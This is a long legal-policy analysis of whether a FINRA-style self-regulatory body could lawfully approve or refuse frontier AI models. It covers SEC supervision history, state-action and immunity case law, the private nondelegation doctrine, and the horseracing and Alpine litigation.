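Congress developed this arrangement in stages. The 1934 Act left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later in the decade, said government should keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hope never to use it.

The Maloney Act of 1938 extended the idea to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the NASD. Membership was legally voluntary, but staying out was expensive because members could refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another.

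In 1975 Congress gave the SEC most of its present powers over rules and discipline. The Cato Institute says the SEC also used informal pressure to shape what self-regulatory organizations did. It calls the whole process "federalization", in which the private body still does much of the daily work while the government increasingly determines the rules.

Some authority also moved from the government to the private regulator. From the 1960s, a broker could stay out of the NASD and have the SEC regulate it directly. Congress ended that option in 1983, after the government had tightened its control over the NASD, and required these firms to join. The 2007 merger concentrated regulation further by combining the NASD with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated its member firms to form FINRA. Most brokerages that had answered to two private regulators now answered to one.

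This history supports Sacks's prediction that a voluntary body can become compulsory, although the change took 45 years for stockbrokers. The history doesn't show that federal control always follows. Cato also concedes that some of the change was justified.

Cato nonetheless wants to avoid a repeat, so it proposes several small private bodies, each under the agency that already handles the subject. A body for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for example, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. A federal agency would keep the power to block a model, or would at least have to review a private body's decision promptly before it took effect. These agencies would know more about their subjects than the SEC does. But a general-purpose model can be risky in several fields at once, so its developer might have to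 satisfy several bodies.

### What a low rate of disapproval can show

FINRA files a few dozen rule changes in a typical year, and the SEC seldom formally rejects one. That alone is not enough to conclude that the SEC approves rules without scrutiny or that FINRA is in charge.

The approval rate can't support either conclusion, because a supervisor with total control and one that never reads the filings could both go a year without rejecting anything. The SEC has to approve any rule that is consistent with the Act, so a high rate partly reflects the legal standard. Rules that take effect on filing don't need approval. FINRA also has little reason to spend months on a proposal that the SEC will reject. Its staff can ask the SEC's staff what they would accept, then amend or withdraw a filing that runs into trouble.

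A low rejection rate shows that open conflict is rare, but not who is in charge. Better evidence would be how often FINRA changes a proposal after the SEC objects and how many proposals began as SEC requests. Disciplinary appeals are similarly hard to interpret. If the SEC upholds most penalties, the reason may be that FINRA is careful, that the SEC is deferential, or that firms with strong cases settled on good terms before any appeal.

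An AI supervisor without enough expertise might reject as few rules as the SEC does, but mainly because it could not tell which ones were flawed.

### Is FINRA a government body in substance?

Roberta Karmel, a law professor and former SEC commissioner, asked this question in *Should Securities Industry Self-Regulatory Organizations Be Considered Government Agencies?* (2008), just after the merger. By then, the SEC's control over SROs had grown, and people from outside the industry had gained influence on their boards. Both changes addressed complaints that the industry was judging itself, but they also reduced its control over its own regulation. If an SRO works like a government agency, it is harder to justify exempting it from an agency's duties.

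William Birdthistle and Todd Henderson went further in *Becoming a Fifth Branch* (2013). Americans sometimes call administrative agencies the "fourth branch" of government, and the two law professors argued that financial SROs were turning into a fifth. They worried that the public would get the worst of both forms, because an SRO that behaves like an agency loses the flexibility and closeness to its industry that justified self-regulation, without taking on the safeguards that bind an agency.

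*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that FINRA exercises executive power because it enforces federal law, but that its officials are not appointed as the Constitution requires. It concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. Morgan is an advocate here, since he works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which has made this argument in a pending court case. But his first step, that FINRA enforces federal law, is hard to deny given section 19(g).

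Defenders of FINRA's private character point out that brokers founded its predecessor, its board hires its staff, and its money comes from fees instead of taxes. Thomas sees the board's distance from the president as a main advantage of the model. Hoefer, who defends a FINRA-style AI body in the Washington Examiner, acknowledges that the newspaper had earlier published an argument for abolishing SROs as an "administrative state inside the administrative state".

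The two sides mostly agree about how FINRA works but disagree about which facts matter. FINRA looks largely governmental if the test is where its power comes from and who makes the final decisions on rules and penalties, but private if the test is who runs it, pays for it and decides what to investigate day to day. The latter facts matter more than critics allow, because most firms deal with FINRA's examiners far more often than with anyone at the SEC. Still, those examiners would have little power if Congress let firms leave FINRA.

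### Steele's lesson from finance, and a reply

Steele warns against locking in a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense, and he draws on finance to argue against relying on an SRO alone.

The Exchange Act gives him a strong argument. FINRA has always enforced fraud laws that Congress wrote, alongside an SEC that can bring its own cases, and state regulators and private lawsuits add further pressure. An AI body would start with much less law behind it. If Congress created the body but put off writing the substantive rules, the industry's own standards could become most of the law on frontier models.

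One reply is that adding a government agency doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch the problem, because public oversight has a poor record too. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to the NASD and later FINRA, and neither uncovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008. The SEC also missed it, despite examining the firm and receiving detailed warnings.

The Los Angeles Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), published on the same day as Steele's, offers a more constructive reply. Its author sits on an advisory board of the nuclear industry's peer-review body. The article separates the regulatory job of learning about new risks, which industry experts may do best, from that of imposing binding rules and penalties. It argues that self-regulation in finance and other industries works largely because firms fear a disaster and the tougher government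 rules that might follow.

That supports an industry role in testing, but it doesn't really answer Steele's objection to self-regulation. Steele thinks the American government may have lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. If so, AI lacks the threat of government intervention that disciplines private regulators in other industries, and an AI body would need explicit public powers behind it even more than FINRA did.

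### Where the analogy is weakest

FINRA decides which firms may trade and punishes those that break the rules. It doesn't test each share, bond or fund to decide whether the public may buy it. It comes closest when it reviews many public offerings before sale, but it checks whether the underwriters' pay and terms are fair, so a terrible investment can pass.

The closest AI equivalent of FINRA would license developers, inspect their safety practices and punish them for breaking the rules, but let them decide when to release each model. Google's proposed annual audits are closer to this than Hassabis's compulsory test or Thomas's pre-deployment evaluations.

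A single decision to approve or refuse an AI model would matter much more than a single FINRA decision about a brokerage. There are more than 3,000 brokerages, so customers can go elsewhere when FINRA expels one. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so refusing one developer's model could keep the most capable model of its time off the market. FINRA can also judge a firm by its trading records and customer complaints, while AI testers have to predict how a model will behave with millions of users.

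The SEC's timetable is also a poor fit for frontier AI. The SEC can spend up to 240 days on a rule, and by then a frontier model may have a successor. It usually reviews FINRA's disciplinary decisions after the misconduct and the penalty, and if it finds an expulsion unjustified, the firm can return. An AI developer that successfully appeals a refusal can't make up the lost time as easily, and letting it release the model during the appeal could expose the public to the danger the testers had found.

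## When do American courts treat a private regulator as part of the government?

The US Constitution mostly restricts the government, not private companies and associations. A developer bringing a constitutional challenge against an approval body would therefore have to connect the body to the government. It could argue that the body is part of the government, in which case constitutional limits would apply to everything the body does. If that failed, it could argue that the government was responsible for a particular decision the private body made, which lawyers call state action. Some constitutional rules, including those on who may appoint officials, apply only if the body itself is part of the government.

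### When the body itself is governmental

The leading test comes from Michael Lebron's dispute with Amtrak, the national passenger railway, over a billboard in New York's Penn Station. Lebron had signed a contract to display a photomontage attacking the Coors beer company's politics, but Amtrak refused to put it up. Chemerinsky, in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp*, notes that Amtrak's statute said it would not be an agency of the United States, although the president appointed its board. An appeals court relied on that disclaimer and ruled against Lebron.

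In 1995 the justices reversed. Under the Supreme Court's *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, a corporation is part of the government for purposes of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, if it meets three conditions:

- The government created it by special law.
- It exists to further governmental objectives.
- The government has permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

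For an AI body, the condition about directors would probably matter most. A special law isn't enough to make a body part of the government. Congress chartered the US Olympic Committee and gave it exclusive rights over the word "Olympic", yet the Supreme Court held in 1987 that the committee was private.

Twenty years after *Lebron*, the Supreme Court considered Amtrak's status again, this time as a regulator. Congress had told Amtrak to write performance standards for passenger trains jointly with the Federal Railroad Administration. The standards affected the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak uses, and the railways objected that Congress could not give such power to a private company. *Dep't of Transp. v. Ass'n of Am. Railroads* (2015) held that Amtrak had acted as a governmental body, because the federal government's control of it in practice mattered more than what Congress had called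 it.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a closer precedent for AI. Congress created it in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals and modelled it on the private SROs of the securities industry. The statute calls it a private nonprofit corporation and says its staff are not government employees. But the SEC appoints all five members, as the Supreme Court explained in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), and every accounting firm that audits public companies must register with the board, pay it a fee and obey its rules.

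Both sides in that case agreed that the board was "part of the Government", so the Supreme Court didn't have to decide the point. The Court left the board in place but struck down a provision that had made its members unusually hard to remove, and since then the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will.

The PCAOB fits Sacks's phrase "fig leaf" better than FINRA does, because it is private only in name. It is part of the government under the Constitution, yet it charges the industry fees and pays far more than the normal government scale. This weakens Thomas's argument for a private body that Congress has never given a direct regulator an SRO's freedom over pay and funding.

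Congress could easily design around a test that depends so heavily on appointments. It could give a body the same powers as the PCAOB but let the industry choose the directors, creating a regulator that the president can't control. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) similarly warns in a July court brief that the FINRA model would let Congress rebuild the independent agencies in another form. Thomas would presumably accept much of that description, because he wants the board to be hard for a president to control.

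### When a private body's decision counts as the government's

A private body that fails the *Lebron* test can still be a state actor for a particular decision. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court gave three examples: the body performs a function that has traditionally belonged only to the government, the government compels the decision, or the government acts jointly with the body. Earlier cases show how much government involvement each requires.

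In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private power company in Pennsylvania cut off a woman's electricity for unpaid bills. The state licensed the company, regulated it closely and had let its rules on disconnection take effect. The Supreme Court still found no state action, because the company had chosen the practice and the regulator had allowed it but never ordered it.

In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), the Supreme Court considered decisions by New York nursing homes to move patients to cheaper care. The state paid most of the patients' bills and reduced its payments when a patient moved. The Court said the government is responsible for a private choice when it has coerced that choice or encouraged it so strongly that the law treats it as the government's own. It found the nursing homes' decisions private because doctors and administrators at the homes had made them by professional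 standards.

On the same day, the court decided *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, in which a private school in Massachusetts had fired staff who opposed its policies. Public money made up at least 90 percent of the school's budget, but the state had no part in the firings. The court held that relying on public money did not make the school part of the government, any more than relying on navy contracts would make a shipbuilder part of it.

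*Halleck* involved a nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels. Two producers claimed that the nonprofit had punished them for a film that criticized it. The Supreme Court (2019) ruled against them because private cable operators had run such channels from the start, so running them had never been a job only for the government. According to Justia's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Court compared the city's choice of the nonprofit to a government licence, contract or monopoly, none of which by itself makes a private body part of the government.

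These rulings make it hard to show that a private organization is acting as the government, because so many private organizations depend on the state in some way. If a licence, a subsidy or an approved rulebook were enough, the Constitution would apply to the internal decisions of most hospitals, banks and universities. Courts therefore ask who made the decision that caused the harm. The person harmed may find the answer unsatisfying, since the state may have created the power that the private body used.

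In *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001), by contrast, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a private association was so entwined with public institutions that its enforcement of a rule against recruiting athletes was state action. The association had punished a school for breaking the rule. Public schools made up 84 percent of the association's members, their officials ran it, and members of the state board of education sat on its committees without a vote.

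The academy won on that point but lost the case in 2007, when the same court held that the association had not violated the academy's right to free speech or due process.

### Why courts treat FINRA as private

FINRA's private status came up again in the spring of 2026, in a disciplinary case it had brought against a broker, Jeffrey Stanley, for allegedly failing to supervise his firm's cash management business. In April he asked for a jury trial and argued that the hearing officer, a FINRA employee, could not be neutral. FINRA's *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Dismiss on Constitutional Grounds* (2026) rejected both, mainly because FINRA is not a state actor. A FINRA employee wrote the order, but it relies on a long line of federal rulings that are more persuasive than his own view.

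In *Desiderio v. NASD* (1999), one of the most important cases, Susan Desiderio objected to an SEC-approved registration form that required her to arbitrate disputes with her employer instead of taking them to a jury. The federal appeals court in New York held that the NASD, FINRA's predecessor, was private. No statute had created it, the government chose none of its leaders and it received no public money. Using essentially the reasoning of *Jackson*, the court added that the SEC's approval of the form had not forced the NASD to adopt it.

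A federal judge in Washington reached the same conclusion on 23 April 2026 in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities. She wrote that under *Lebron* "the question is not close". AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she ruled for FINRA on seven of eight counts and lacked jurisdiction over the eighth, which concerned jury trials. Alpine planned to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

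There is little authority on the other side. Katten's *Recent DC Circuit Court of Appeals Case Brings FINRA to the Forefront* cites a 1971 opinion in which a federal appeals court remarked that the American Stock Exchange's "intimate involvement" with the SEC subjected it to due process. The remark was not necessary to that decision, and it predates both *Jackson* and *Blum*.

A broker has a better argument when the private regulator investigates jointly with the government. *Is FINRA a State Actor* (2014) describes the case of Frank Quattrone, a banker who invoked his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination and refused to testify to the NASD while he was under criminal investigation for the same conduct. The NASD replied that the amendment restricts only the government, and barred him from the industry until he testified. But the investigation involved three regulators, and one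 of the letters to him had described it as joint. In 2006 the SEC set the penalty aside because the NASD had not held a hearing on whether it had acted jointly with the government.

An AI body could easily face this problem. After a serious incident, its staff might question a developer's engineers while federal investigators looked into the same event. If the two groups planned the interviews together, an engineer who refused to answer could have a strong claim to constitutional protection, even if the body was otherwise private.

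Special legal powers might also matter. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), an appeals court held that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit, was a governmental entity, largely because statutes gave it law-enforcement powers that ordinary citizens lack. The Sixth Circuit cited *Ackerman* in *Smith v. SEC* (2026), a case about FINRA, but didn't decide whether FINRA is governmental. An AI body with statutory power to seize records or enter data centres might resemble the National Center more than FINRA.

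### Private under the Constitution, yet immune from damages

Courts give FINRA immunity from damages claims over its regulatory work because the SEC would otherwise have to do that work, and the SEC is itself immune.

*Standard Investment Chartered v. NASD* (2011) shows how far immunity can extend. Before the merger that created FINRA, the NASD asked its members to approve new by-laws, offered each of them $35,000, and told them that tax law did not allow a larger payment. One member sued, claiming the statement about tax law was false. The appeals court in New York held that the NASD was immune because changing the by-laws was closely connected to its regulatory role, although a dispute about what an association told its own members looks more like ordinary company business.

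In 2007 another appeals court refused to give the NASD immunity over advertisements promoting companies on the Nasdaq market, because advertising is a commercial activity. By the same logic, an AI body with statutory duties would probably be immune if it wrongly refused a model, but less clearly so if it advertised the safety of models it had approved. A purely private body would have no regulatory duties from Congress to support a claim of immunity.

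Critics say self-regulatory organizations get the benefits of being both private and governmental. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, objects to a regulator that is "private when convenient" and governmental when it uses coercive power. Brokers can also argue both positions in court. InvestmentNews' *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution* reports on firms that bring claims against FINRA as a private actor and, in the alternative, list the constitutional violations that would follow if it were a government actor.

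FINRA barred the broker Frank Black from the industry for life, and he appealed to the SEC in May 2019. The SEC set the bar aside about four and a half years later. Black had meanwhile sued and asked for only $100 in damages, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina held in *Black v. SEC* (2026) that FINRA and the SEC were both immune. The judge agreed with an appeals judge's view that FINRA "subverts the constitutional design", but he no longer had jurisdiction to rule on it.

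Defenders can reply that the state action doctrine settles who must follow the Constitution, while immunity lets people make difficult judgments without fear of being sued. Arbitrators have a similar immunity, and it doesn't make them government officials. The Exchange Act also requires FINRA to bring specific charges, give the accused a chance to answer and keep a record, so brokers have procedural rights without needing constitutional ones.

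This reply shows that the law is consistent, but it doesn't much help somebody in Black's position. Making FINRA part of the government wouldn't necessarily help him either, because the government has its own immunity. The more serious problem in his case was that the bar remained in force during a long review. For an AI body, Congress could limit such delays by setting deadlines for appeals, and it could also allow damages for refusals made in bad faith.

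### How the three designs would fare

SAFA would almost certainly count as private under *Lebron*, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are creating it by agreement and the government has no reported right so far to choose its directors. Its refusals to approve models would normally be private decisions too, even if large customers treated them as final.

Hiring former officials to run SAFA wouldn't change this. Giving serving officials a large share of the seats might, because SAFA would then be more like the association in *Brentwood*. Deciding cases jointly with CAISI might too. If CAISI only supplied test results and SAFA judged them for itself, the decision would probably remain private. If an agency told SAFA to refuse a particular model, the developer would have a good argument that the government was responsible for the refusal. Informal pressure from officials is harder to classify.

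A supervised SRO's founding statute would probably meet the first two *Lebron* conditions, but Thomas's version would still fail the third. The agency could veto new board members but not appoint them, and even if Congress named the first independent members, the government wouldn't permanently control a majority of the board. If Congress let the agency appoint most of the board, as the SEC does for the PCAOB, the body would become part of the government. Nobody has said publicly who would appoint the leaders of the regulator that Bessent helped to plan, so its status is impossible to predict.

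Even if the SRO is private, some of its refusals to approve a model might be state action. If its testers judge a model under a standard that the SRO wrote and the agency approved, *Jackson* and *Blum* suggest that the refusal is private. But suppose the agency wrote the standard itself, and the standard bars from the market any model that scores above a certain level on a biological-weapons test. Once the testers know the score, they have no real choice, and the refusal looks much more like the government's.

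The Supreme Court dealt with a similar situation in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), where federal rules required private railways to test crews for drugs after serious accidents and allowed them to test after some other incidents. The Court applied the constitutional limits on searches to both kinds of test, because the government had done more than let private employers make their own choices.

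If the supervising agency itself suspends a model, the suspension is a government act whatever the SRO's status. Under Thomas's July plan, the agency would impose most of the serious penalties, so developers would probably bring many of their constitutional claims against the agency and have less need to argue about the SRO's status.

According to the FINRA order, brokers give up any right to a jury when they register, because they agree to follow FINRA's procedures. This argument is less convincing when they must register to work at all. Judge Eric Murphy asked in *Smith* whether Congress may in effect force people to give up this right as a condition of entering a lawful occupation (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Eric Smith had never registered with FINRA, but it could discipline him because he controlled a firm that had.

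Thomas's foreign developers would be in a similar position. They would have to obey the SRO without being able to vote in it, so they could hardly be said to have agreed to its procedures as club members do. But their lack of consent would not prove that the SRO was governmental. *Between Contract and Command* (2026) suggests a middle course for FINRA that would accept its contractual authority over members but let the SEC or a federal court decide the case afresh when FINRA expels a firm or enforces federal law against a non-member.

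Licensed verifiers would usually count as private under both tests. A government licence did not make the power company in *Jackson* a state actor, and a verifier that applies professional testing standards resembles the doctors in *Blum*. This should hold even if the law forbids a launch without a verifier's approval. A developer could challenge the law itself as a government act, but would find it much harder to attribute one verifier's technical judgment to the government.

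The result could change if the licensing authority told verifiers how to decide a particular case or threatened to withdraw the licence of any verifier that passed a certain model. It might also change if the statute gave verifiers investigative powers like those that mattered in *Ackerman*. A developer probably could not persuade a court that deciding which dangerous products may be sold is a traditional government function, because private bodies have long tested and certified products, and approving frontier models is too new to be a tradition for anyone.

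### What changes if the body is governmental

Due process is the most immediate consequence of treating a private regulator as part of the government. Before keeping a model off the market, a governmental body would normally have to tell the developer why and give it a fair chance to respond. An urgent danger could justify acting first and holding the hearing soon afterwards. A statute can impose the same requirements on a private body, so constitutional status would matter most for who may decide the case.

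The FINRA order is probably right that working for the body that brings a case doesn't by itself make someone biased, since salaried city judges are in a similar position. But in *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a board of self-employed optometrists could not decide charges against optometrists who worked for a rival chain, because the board members stood to gain customers. In 2016, an appeals court ruled against Amtrak on related grounds, holding that due process did not allow a self-interested company to regulate its competitors.

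These cases would create legal problems for an AI body whose board included executives of the leading developers. The executives could probably help write technical advice, but they would have to stay out of decisions about a rival's model. That rule would also be sensible for a private body.

**Free speech** could matter as much, because a government approval rule might count as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has heard it. That depends on whether the First Amendment applies. Some courts have held that it protects computer code, but it is unclear how far that protection extends to model weights or a model's answers. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to either approve a film quickly or go to court and prove that it was unprotected. Anthropic's draft bill takes a broadly similar approach, requiring the Commerce Department to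 ask a judge to stop a release.

The First Amendment would protect a private body such as SAFA rather than restrict it. The body could claim a right to publish an unfavourable opinion of a model, although it might still be liable for false factual statements.

Officials with significant federal authority would also generally need **appointment** by the president, a court or the head of a department, as Congress provides. Thomas's arrangement, in which member developers elect some directors and the sitting directors must agree to new ones, would not meet that requirement. His board is possible only if the body is private or Congress limits the board to giving advice.

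The government may also have to use a jury when it seeks fines for some kinds of misconduct. The Supreme Court required this for SEC fraud penalties in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), though the requirement might not apply to every breach of an AI testing rule. Investigations could also become harder. According to National Law Review, FINRA might no longer be able to punish brokers for refusing to cooperate if the Constitution applied to it. An AI developer's engineers also have a Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, but the company itself does not.

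Congress decides which bodies public-records and administrative-procedure laws cover. The Supreme Court said in *Lebron* that the disclaimer in Amtrak's statute controls its status under laws like these, even though it can't remove constitutional limits. The Justice Department has described Amtrak's status the same way. A body can therefore be governmental under the First Amendment and still have no duty to consult the public on its rules or answer requests for documents.

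Congress can also impose these duties without making a body governmental for every purpose. It has applied the Freedom of Information Act to Amtrak in years when it receives a federal subsidy. An AI statute should specify whether the Act covers the body, because Hassabis wants to keep the body's test questions secret. The Act exempts classified material and trade secrets, but questions that the body wrote itself might not fit either exemption.

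## How much control must the government keep when a private body's approval is compulsory?

An approval body that courts treat as private avoids most constitutional limits, but it must satisfy the private nondelegation doctrine, which requires a government agency to supervise it and keep the final say. The doctrine matters little while developers can ignore the body. Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, calls the moment when Congress makes participation compulsory "the constitutional hinge".

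Judges agree that the government must supervise the private body, but they disagree about how much supervision is enough, especially when the body investigates and punishes people as well as writing rules.

### From coal prices to telephone fees

The doctrine's main precedents come from the coal industry of the 1930s. One federal law required smaller coal producers to adopt the wages and hours that the largest producers negotiated with their miners. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the justices presumed that public officials were disinterested but saw that private producers might have interests opposed to their rivals'.

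Congress then gave a federal commission the final say. Boards of coal producers could still propose minimum prices, but the commission could approve, reject or modify them. The Supreme Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). The producers were as self-interested as before, so the difference lay in the commission's power over their proposals.

The Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecom companies to make phone and internet service affordable across the country. A private nonprofit estimates the programme's costs and the companies' revenues, and the FCC uses those estimates to set each company's contribution. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court said it was enough that the figures "cannot go into effect without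 an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

This makes it fairly easy for an AI body to write rules lawfully. The supervising agency must be able to reject or change a new benchmark, but the Court did not set a minimum review time or number of rejections. Thomas concedes that the agency must approve every new rule, but he could still get the fast updates he wants if the agency cleared routine ones within a day or two. Hoefer's demand for "load-bearing" federal review is good policy, but the Constitution seems to require less.

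*Consumers' Research* is a weaker precedent for decisions about individual models. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) identifies four facts that made the nonprofit subordinate to the FCC. The FCC appointed its board and approved its budget, the nonprofit made no policy, it had to follow the FCC's directions, and the FCC could review its work afresh. In the Supreme Court's words, the nonprofit was "just doing arithmetic". Testers who decide whether a model gives too much help with a pathogen must use far more judgment.

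### Could rival developers sit on the board?

In 2015 the Supreme Court decided that Amtrak was part of the government. The freight railways continued their challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which ruled in 2016 that Congress had violated due process by letting Amtrak regulate railways that compete with it for use of the same tracks. Amtrak was supposed to run itself as a business, so the court thought it was too self-interested to regulate its competitors, even though it was part of the government.

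The law had allowed an arbitrator to settle the standards if Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration disagreed, so Amtrak could get its way over the agency's objection. In 2018 the same court fixed this by removing only the arbitration provision. Amtrak could still write standards with the agency, but the agency was now free to refuse them.

By that reasoning, Thomas's board could probably vote on rules, because the supervising agency would have to approve them. Its role in individual cases is harder to defend. A developer that was refused approval would appeal first to the board. If the board had the same numbers as FINRA's, the developer's rivals would hold 10 of the 22 seats and, if they voted together, would need only two independent members for a majority. Thomas thinks rivalry would help enforcement because "members want their rivals scrutinized". He may be right, but a similar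 motive troubled the Supreme Court in *Carter Coal*.

The private body that regulates American horseracing survived a similar objection, largely because federal law bars people with a financial interest in the horses from its board. As Duncan notes, the challengers relied on the members' biographies and had no evidence of such interests. If an AI executive sat on a similar board, her shares in her own company would be that evidence. The simplest solution is to let industry members vote on rules but have only the independent members decide whether to approve individual models.

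### The horseracing cases

In 2020 Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The FTC supervises the Authority. Congress modelled this arrangement on the SEC's supervision of FINRA, so the lawsuits over the horseracing scheme are the best guide to how judges would treat a new SRO for AI.

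At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in November 2022. About six weeks later Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, using almost the same words that give the SEC its power over FINRA's rules.

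The amendment largely settled the argument about rules, but the courts still disagree about enforcement.

| Date | Court | Rulemaking | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Fifth Circuit | Unconstitutional | Not decided |
| March 2023, after the amendment | Sixth Circuit | Challenge rejected | Challenge rejected |
| July 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Challenge rejected | Unconstitutional |
| September 2024 | Eighth Circuit | Challenge rejected | Challenge rejected, with one judge dissenting |
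| June 2025 | Supreme Court | Sent back for reconsideration | Sent back for reconsideration |
| December 2025 | Sixth Circuit | Challenge rejected | Challenge rejected |
| June 2026 | Fifth Circuit | Challenge rejected | Unconstitutional |

The Supreme Court left the question undecided in 2025. It set aside all three appeals court judgments and asked the courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, as the Sixth Circuit explained in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. SCOTUSblog dates the order in the Eighth Circuit's case, *Walmsley v. Federal Trade Commission*, to 30 June 2025. The Eighth Circuit had not ruled again when Mondaq published its *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, after the Fifth Circuit's ruling of June 2026.

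Both remaining rulings are now before the Supreme Court. Oklahoma and its allies filed a petition against the Sixth Circuit's decision on 15 May 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The federal government has asked the justices to overturn the Fifth Circuit's decision. *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the authority as a private entity that proposes rules and "assist[s]" the FTC. The main dispute is whether "assist" fairly describes what the authority does. The petitions were still pending on 8 September, when the Congressional Research Service published its summary.

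The scheme has stayed in force in the meantime, partly because the Supreme Court suspended the Fifth Circuit's 2024 decision (Bloomberg Law, *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit*, 2026). But its effects differ by state. Mondaq reports that Texas tracks, which are outside the scheme, cannot broadcast their races to other states, while Louisiana tracks can because an injunction protects them. Such differences would be much harder to manage for AI, since a developer normally releases a model in every state at once. Any developer with a plausible reason to sue in Texas would probably do so.

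### Why rulemaking and enforcement fared differently

A new rule affects nobody until it comes into force, so an agency can review all of it beforehand. Enforcement involves separate acts such as searches, demands for records, charges and fines. Most of these have consequences as soon as they happen, so an agency that reviews a case only at the end can cancel the fine but cannot undo the search.

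Duncan bases the Fifth Circuit's ruling mainly on this difference. The racing authority can begin an investigation, demand documents and impose a penalty without asking the FTC. It had issued 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026. In one case, private investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had forgotten in his trailer. They fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

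The authority can also sue people in federal court to stop violations, and the statute gives the FTC no role in those lawsuits. Duncan compares the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers while the police review the fines afterwards, and most people would say those enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

The Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result partly because the challengers had attacked the entire statute, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The court thought it could operate lawfully because an administrative judge and possibly the FTC can review a penalty, and the FTC could write rules that required the authority to ask permission before it acted. Duncan replies that Congress divided the work between the two bodies and an agency can't change that division by rule.

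The Fifth Circuit has the better argument about what supervision means, since a power the FTC might use later does not protect someone after investigators have searched their barn. But the Sixth Circuit was right to be cautious about striking down a whole enforcement system that the FTC might have been able to fix. Congress can avoid the problem in an AI statute by giving the supervising agency the power to approve, stop or take over any investigation.

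Thomas's July design already has some of this. His supervising agency could enforce the rules directly, and he accepts that exclusive enforcement by the SRO would raise nondelegation problems. But he would still let the SRO examine developers and order extra tests or stricter monitoring without advance approval. The Fifth Circuit's objection covers those steps too, because it was about investigations as well as fines. Duncan thought FINRA's position was different because the SEC can investigate and sue brokers itself and can withdraw FINRA's registration, but he said he was not deciding whether FINRA is constitutional.

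When testers refuse to approve an AI model, they deny the developer permission for something it hasn't done yet. The refusal is neither a rule nor a punishment, and the developer may have done nothing wrong. The closest precedent concerns a private regulator that tried to exclude a company from its market.

### What Alpine won and what it didn't

FINRA accused the brokerage Alpine Securities of violating an earlier disciplinary order and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. Alpine sued, and in July 2023 the D.C. Circuit halted the proceeding while it considered the case. *D.C. Circuit Grants Injunction in Constitutional Challenge to Private Regulator* (2024), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the court's order, described the private nondelegation doctrine as "dead to both academia and the courts" and suggested that the case might revive it.

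In their full decision on 22 November 2024, the judges held by two votes to one that Alpine was likely to succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had a chance to review the expulsion. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Faces Constitutional Challenges After Appeal Ducks Issues* (2025) calls this the first successful blow to FINRA's enforcement power. The ruling was narrow. FINRA could continue the proceeding and reach a decision, but the expulsion could not take effect until the SEC had reviewed it or Alpine had missed the deadline to seek review.

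The majority refused to stop the proceeding itself and left Alpine's other constitutional claims open. Judge Justin Walker would have stopped it because he thought FINRA used significant executive power throughout with too little SEC review. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* points out that the majority twice mentioned that FINRA was not enforcing a federal statute or an SEC regulation in this proceeding. An AI body that refused a model for failing a test required by Congress might therefore get less leeway than FINRA did.

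Chief Justice John Roberts denied a stay in March 2025, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The trial judge in Washington then took it up again and ruled mostly for FINRA in April 2026. The 2024 decision was only a prediction about who would win, so it doesn't establish that every exclusion from a market needs prior government review.

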